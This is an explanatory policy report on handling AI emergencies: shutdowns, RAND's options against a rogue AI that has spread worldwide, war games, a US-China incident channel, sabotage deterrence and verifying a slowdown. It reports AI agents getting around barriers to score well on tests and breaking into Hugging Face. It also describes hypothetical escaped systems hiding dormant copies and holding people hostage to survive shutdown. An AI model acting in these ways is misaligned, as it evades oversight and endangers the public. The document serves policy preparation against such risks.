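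Shutting down a reactor may not end an emergency, because nuclear fuel goes on producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. Similarly, programs that AI agents had already started could keep doing harm after the model stopped. The comparison no longer holds once an AI system has copied itself to other computers, because a reactor stays in one place.

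False alarms limit how much a circuit-breaker should be able to switch off. A monitor that checks for danger every hour and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would cause almost one false alarm a year. That rate would be tolerable if each false alarm paused a lab, but not if it blacked out a country. Gruetzemacher likewise considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except possibly in extreme cases where people could no longer act themselves.

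Choosing between the two approaches also requires knowing which kind of incident is under way, and the scheme leaves detection to later work. OpenAI's agents in July are hard to classify because they were trying to do well on their tests but actively got around barriers to do so. A simpler rule would be to automate narrow, reversible measures in both kinds of incident and leave broad measures to people.

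### RAND's assessment of the extreme options

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, governments might consider far more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that the system threatens people with catastrophe and endangers the government's survival, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

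The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can know how well this would work without doing it. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.

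The pulses could also wreck power grids. People would then lose the electricity and communications they need to respond, while the AI system might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

The second option is to shut down the internet. A government could interfere with the systems that route traffic or look up web addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. This might slow an AI system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. A complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner. Gruetzemacher points out that partial disruption could still help, although copies would probably continue to spread.

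Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cost of such a shutdown at tens of trillions of dollars and said thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. These are rough figures from a public conversation, not a study. Russell argued that an AI system that had taken over the internet could use the threat of this harm to hold people to ransom.

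The third option is to send out specialised AI. A "hunter/killer" would look for copies of the escaped system and delete them, while "digital vermin" would spread quickly and compete with it for computing resources. These tools are more targeted than the other options, but they are speculative and could get out of control themselves. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the computers, networks and power that the escaped system depends on.

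Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, that countries need to plan together beforehand, and that preventing such a spread matters most. The analysis is preliminary, and it leaves out some of the more promising responses because it focuses on what one country could do alone. It also gives little reason to reject the narrow measures, which could work while the system was still in one place.

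Even after successful containment, turning everything back on would be risky. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on personal devices, ready to restart when restrictions ended. Restored systems should therefore start in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be safer, but so expensive that governments would probably try it only after an almost unimaginable disaster.

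### Getting people to agree to a shutdown

The people able to shut down the computation must also be persuaded to do it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed this problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. During a shutdown, the public might not know whether AI had caused the trouble or whether a government or technology company was abusing its power.

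The July attack gives this argument some support. Hugging Face couldn't at first tell whose agents had broken in, even though the agents apparently weren't trying to turn people against each other.

People might also have good reasons to refuse. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that giving up AI systems is risky when other companies and countries keep using theirs. Theft would add to this risk. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that if a lab delayed a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or its methods would leak or be stolen. The lab would then have stopped its own copy while a less careful developer continued.

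Christiano therefore wants labs to slow down now, by not training larger and more capable models, until they are able to slow down safely later. He isn't asking them to give up AI. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. In his first lecture, he acknowledged that any such number is a subjective opinion, not based on a quantitative model or comparable past events.

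Mowshowitz responded to the interview rather than the lectures. He suspects that many people doubt a central step in the argument, that a future version of the July attack could grow until humanity struggled to recover. He finds this step plausible but lists ways it could fail. The system might stop seeking further control once it got its reward, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. These possibilities make a takeover less certain without making a shutdown easier to organise.

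A data-centre operator who receives an urgent call to shut down, followed by another cancelling the order, needs a way to tell which is genuine. Governments and operators could prevent some of this confusion by agreeing in advance on named officials, a separate phone line, and a rule that two people must confirm each order. They could also practise with the staff who would turn off the machines.

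Officials would also be more willing to order a shutdown if people could survive it, so Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Large power plants would also keep a physical shutdown control that no one could override through a computer network, and restarting the plants would require two people to prove their identity in person.

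## War games and crisis communication between states

A foreign government that hears something has happened inside another country's lab has far less information to rely on than data-centre operators, who can check a shutdown order with officials they already know.

Suppose Chinese intelligence picked up a rumour that an American model had scored far higher than forecast. Analysts in Beijing couldn't test the model, and only a few people at the lab would know the score. The lab might have found a trick that works on one test, or a method that would keep the United States ahead for good. Waiting for better evidence would be risky, because if the lab had found such a method, China's chance to respond could disappear within weeks. American officials would face the same problem if the rumour were about a Chinese lab.

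Leaders already talk as if the race will have a single winner. After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). RAND has warned that the prospect of either country achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) would probably raise tensions and could push the two towards conflict. Researchers disagree about when the danger would be greatest. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether it would come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A sudden jump could combine the two, since rivals would be racing without knowing how close AGI was.

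### An attack with no known attacker

Nobody has lived through such a crisis, so researchers study it with war games, in which people play officials and respond to an invented emergency. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of these games. Girven describes one series in which RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a loss-of-control scenario, each with 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

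In the first round, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players had to advise the president on how to respond. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

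The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

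These responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly ask China for close cooperation in the second week after spending the first mobilising against it. The players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they didn't know whether another attack was coming. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

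Smith and colleagues recorded what the players wished they had. The players had no fast way to trace an agent to its owner or to tell an accident from an attack, and they didn't know which systems to disconnect first. Some doubted that ordinary communications could still be trusted. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before the crisis so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

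Players predictably asked for the attacker's identity, since the designers had withheld it. The conflict between their preferred responses is more informative, because nothing in the script required it. The week's delay is realistic, since OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. RAND may give players in future runs a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would help test whether they then act differently.

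### A company that claims to have reached AGI

Another RAND scenario comes closer to a capability jump. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs that opened with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The players then learned that a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and wanted direct government support.

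In this scenario, which involved no accident or attack, the players had to decide whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to assess both questions quickly. Many recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy rules, and some saw a case for giving labs access to classified data.

The players disagreed about China. Those who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had the same evidence about the model, so a better test of the model would not have settled the argument by itself.

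A company asking for public money has a reason to exaggerate, and even an honestly reported score can mislead a foreign government. For example, analysts abroad who saw only the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores would have had good reason for alarm.

### What a war game can show

War games are good at exposing missing information and unclear authority. If several groups of experienced officials all ask for a list of systems to disconnect, and no such list exists, that is a gap whether or not the scenario ever happens, and someone should write the list.

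War games can't show how likely their scenarios are. RAND's designers decided that the agents would spread worldwide within a week, so repeating the exercise would give no evidence of how probable that is. Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop mostly through particular crises, and they use games to prepare for these crises rather than predict them. A real adviser who recommends a military response also takes a risk that a player in a two-hour exercise does not.

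In both RAND scenarios, everyone played an American official and the script determined what China did. Such a game can't show how a misunderstanding would grow as two governments reacted to each other. In a July 2026 exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent could respond to unexpected moves, but because it learned from past operations, it may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they feared falling permanently behind.

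The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments and labs, and one of them plays the AI systems. About 25 such exercises informed the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The exercise lets players see how a lab's decision affects a rival government and how the AI systems might exploit the rivalry. But it starts from the group's expectation that AI research will soon be automated, so rapid progress during a game isn't evidence for that expectation.

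For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. The crisis began when criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A scenario like this also raises the question of what a government owes neighbouring countries when a model it sponsored harms them.

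### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The back channel that RAND's players wanted in 2025 now exists, at least on paper. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue.

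On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

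The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment could help prevent automated systems from escalating a crisis before anyone understands it. But it wouldn't restrain a leader who ordered an attack because of a false rumour, and people can disagree about which operations are "major".

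In September, each government published one sentence about the incident channel, and neither sentence defines an incident. The definition matters because some events are much easier to report than others. If a model escaped from an American lab, for example, the US government could describe the signs of an infected system and ask Chinese cloud companies to look for them without revealing how the lab had built the model.

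A capability jump gives the leading country no such reason to call. Its rival would learn from a warning that a breakthrough was possible and roughly when it had happened. Bessent insists that the United States "must stay ahead". A more limited notice might still be acceptable. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The leading country could similarly tell its rival that a lab was halting a large training run for safety reasons and that no military operation was under way, without disclosing the model's score.

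A phone line also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The officials on the AI channel would need authority to reply without waiting for a political decision, and technical staff who could understand the message. Regular tests of the line would show whether they had that authority and staff.

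Trust is limited in other ways. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States placed new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Frudd, Bessent has also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. If officials assumed China was responsible for the next attack, they could begin the wrong response without using the channel.

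### Agreements drafted before the crisis

The channel lets the two governments talk, but they would still have to agree on what to do. Chatham House recommends that they negotiate as much as possible beforehand and keep the result ready "off the shelf" until a crisis creates the political will to use it. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A draft led by the United States had existed for years, so governments could finish the agreement fairly quickly once they were ready.

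Such a text needs a fixed core in which states agree on the main duties, the terms and how to handle violations. The rest should be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should enforce it, because setting up a new one takes too long. For an escaped model, the core might require each country to search its large data centres within a day of a warning. Separate modules could cover stolen weights, shared forensic evidence and the reopening of networks.

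Chatham House also proposes that states agree on red lines in advance, so that crossing one would trigger particular procedures. Governments could then debate what counts as dangerous before a crisis, rather than while they are also arguing about what just happened. A draft is still not binding, and whether anyone uses it depends on politics at the time. But finishing a nearly complete text is faster than starting from nothing, and the negotiators would already know each other.

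Companies would have to provide the information, because they hold most of the evidence about how AI systems behave. Chatham House wants labs to keep emergency channels to governments and to one another, and to share whatever doesn't affect national security or competition. It also proposes that countries jointly investigate incidents and announce who or what was responsible. The long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how harmful it can be to leave such a question unresolved.

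Teams of technical experts could help with the investigation. Chatham House thinks allies should form these teams first, since their AI safety institutes already test models together. That is the most practical way to start, but a team only of American allies would struggle to convince Beijing that an American model had escaped by accident, so at least one Chinese expert would have to see the evidence.

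### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If one country tried to race ahead anyway, its rivals could threaten to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers are already in this position, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance could begin with spying and covert sabotage of a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally to physical strikes. Each state would hold back from such a bid because it expected the others to respond this way.

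MAIM is attractive because it requires no treaty and little trust. A cautious government can also use it to argue to its own labs that a reckless project might provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the arrangement more stable by explaining how they would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that don't reveal commercial secrets.

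The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Critics think the comparison is weak. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS argue that a state can't see an AI project approaching a dangerous level the way it can see a missile launch, and can't be sure that sabotage would set the project back far enough. In a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar doubts and worried that the threat could itself encourage conflict.

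Automated research makes both problems worse. The most important progress may be in software, which satellites can't photograph. Wrecking a cluster would destroy computing power, but the lab could keep a 100-kilobyte description of its new training method elsewhere and restart on other chips. An attacker would therefore risk a war without knowing how long the attack would delay the lab.

Supporters can reply that deterrence can influence leaders without being reliable. A government might hesitate even at a 20% chance of losing a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars. This argument is plausible for a deliberate race to dominance. It is weaker for an unexpected jump, because the lab's government could not have chosen to avoid it and a frightened rival may have to decide how to respond within days.

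### Verifying a slowdown

The alternative is for rivals to agree to slow down and to check that everyone does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) takes this approach. Checking is the hard part, and it matters because a state that slowed down while its rival secretly continued could end up far behind.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or someone defeated it, the others could still reveal a violation.

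A monitoring device might record a digital fingerprint of the data passing between chips, while the lab declares what each job was for. Inspectors would then choose pieces of the work at random. A computer that both sides trust would repeat those pieces inside the data centre and report only whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the computation instead of all of it. If 2% of the pieces came from forbidden work, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance. These would also be the chances of catching a violation if repeating the computation always exposed a false declaration, which engineers would have to demonstrate.

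Sampling covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. They would have to find the others through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so a smaller cluster could escape notice. As training became more efficient, smaller and smaller clusters could do the forbidden work. An agreement that limited large training runs but let automated research continue would become harder to verify every month.

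Much of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent, so in a crisis next year, states could threaten sabotage more readily than they could verify a slowdown. But sabotage only punishes a suspected race and can't show, as inspections can, that there isn't one. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse such monitoring to concentrate power.

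### What a sealed facility changes

Isolation affects both strategies because the barriers that prevent theft also prevent rivals from observing the research. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a rival government puts the harm of falling permanently behind at 100 and its own losses from carrying out sabotage, including those from retaliation, at 15. It attacks if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than 15.

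| What the rival knows | Chance it is about to fall behind for good | Chance sabotage would prevent this | Expected harm prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open facility, progress looks normal | 10% | 50% | 5 | Hold back |
| Open facility, rumour of a jump | 40% | 50% | 20 | Attack |
| Sealed facility, same rumour | 40% | 20% | 8 | Hold back |
| Sealed facility, rival assumes the worst | 80% | 20% | 16 | Attack |
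| Sealed facility, inspectors confirm a slowdown | 10% | 20% | 2 | Hold back |

Sealing the facility makes an attack less likely to succeed, which protects the lab but weakens the threat that was supposed to restrain it. It also leaves the rival with much less information about the lab. The rival could become more or less likely to attack, depending on which effect is larger, and a government that already distrusts the other side may well assume the worst.

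If an air gap keeps a rival from reaching the cluster through a network, the rival may instead attack the power supply or use explosives. Both are harder to deny than a cyberattack and more likely to start a war. Covert sabotage would still be possible, though. The Stuxnet malware, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

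A sealed facility would be hard to inspect for other reasons too. The entry rules in the draft standard for security level 5 would make it hard to bring in a foreign monitoring device, because the device could be used to steal the weights. Staff who live on site under travel restrictions would have fewer chances to contact a whistleblowing programme. The host country might also refuse to let anyone learn how well its defences work.

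But the two aims conflict less than they seem to, because an inspector needs to take out very little information. A device that made 1,000 checks a day and reported one bit for each, match or no match, would take 800 days to send out 100 kilobytes, enough to describe one new training method. An isolated network also has few connections, so inspectors would know where to put their devices.

Both sides would have to trust the devices. In one method from nuclear arms control, the host receives several identical units, chooses one at random to install, and takes another apart to look for hidden functions. The inspecting country would also need assurance that the host hadn't altered the installed unit.

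Isolated data centres will need space, cabling and approved equipment for inspectors if any agreement is to cover them, and these are much easier to arrange before a building is finished. A government that sealed its most advanced lab without planning for inspection would have to open it during a crisis, when it would most want to keep it closed.
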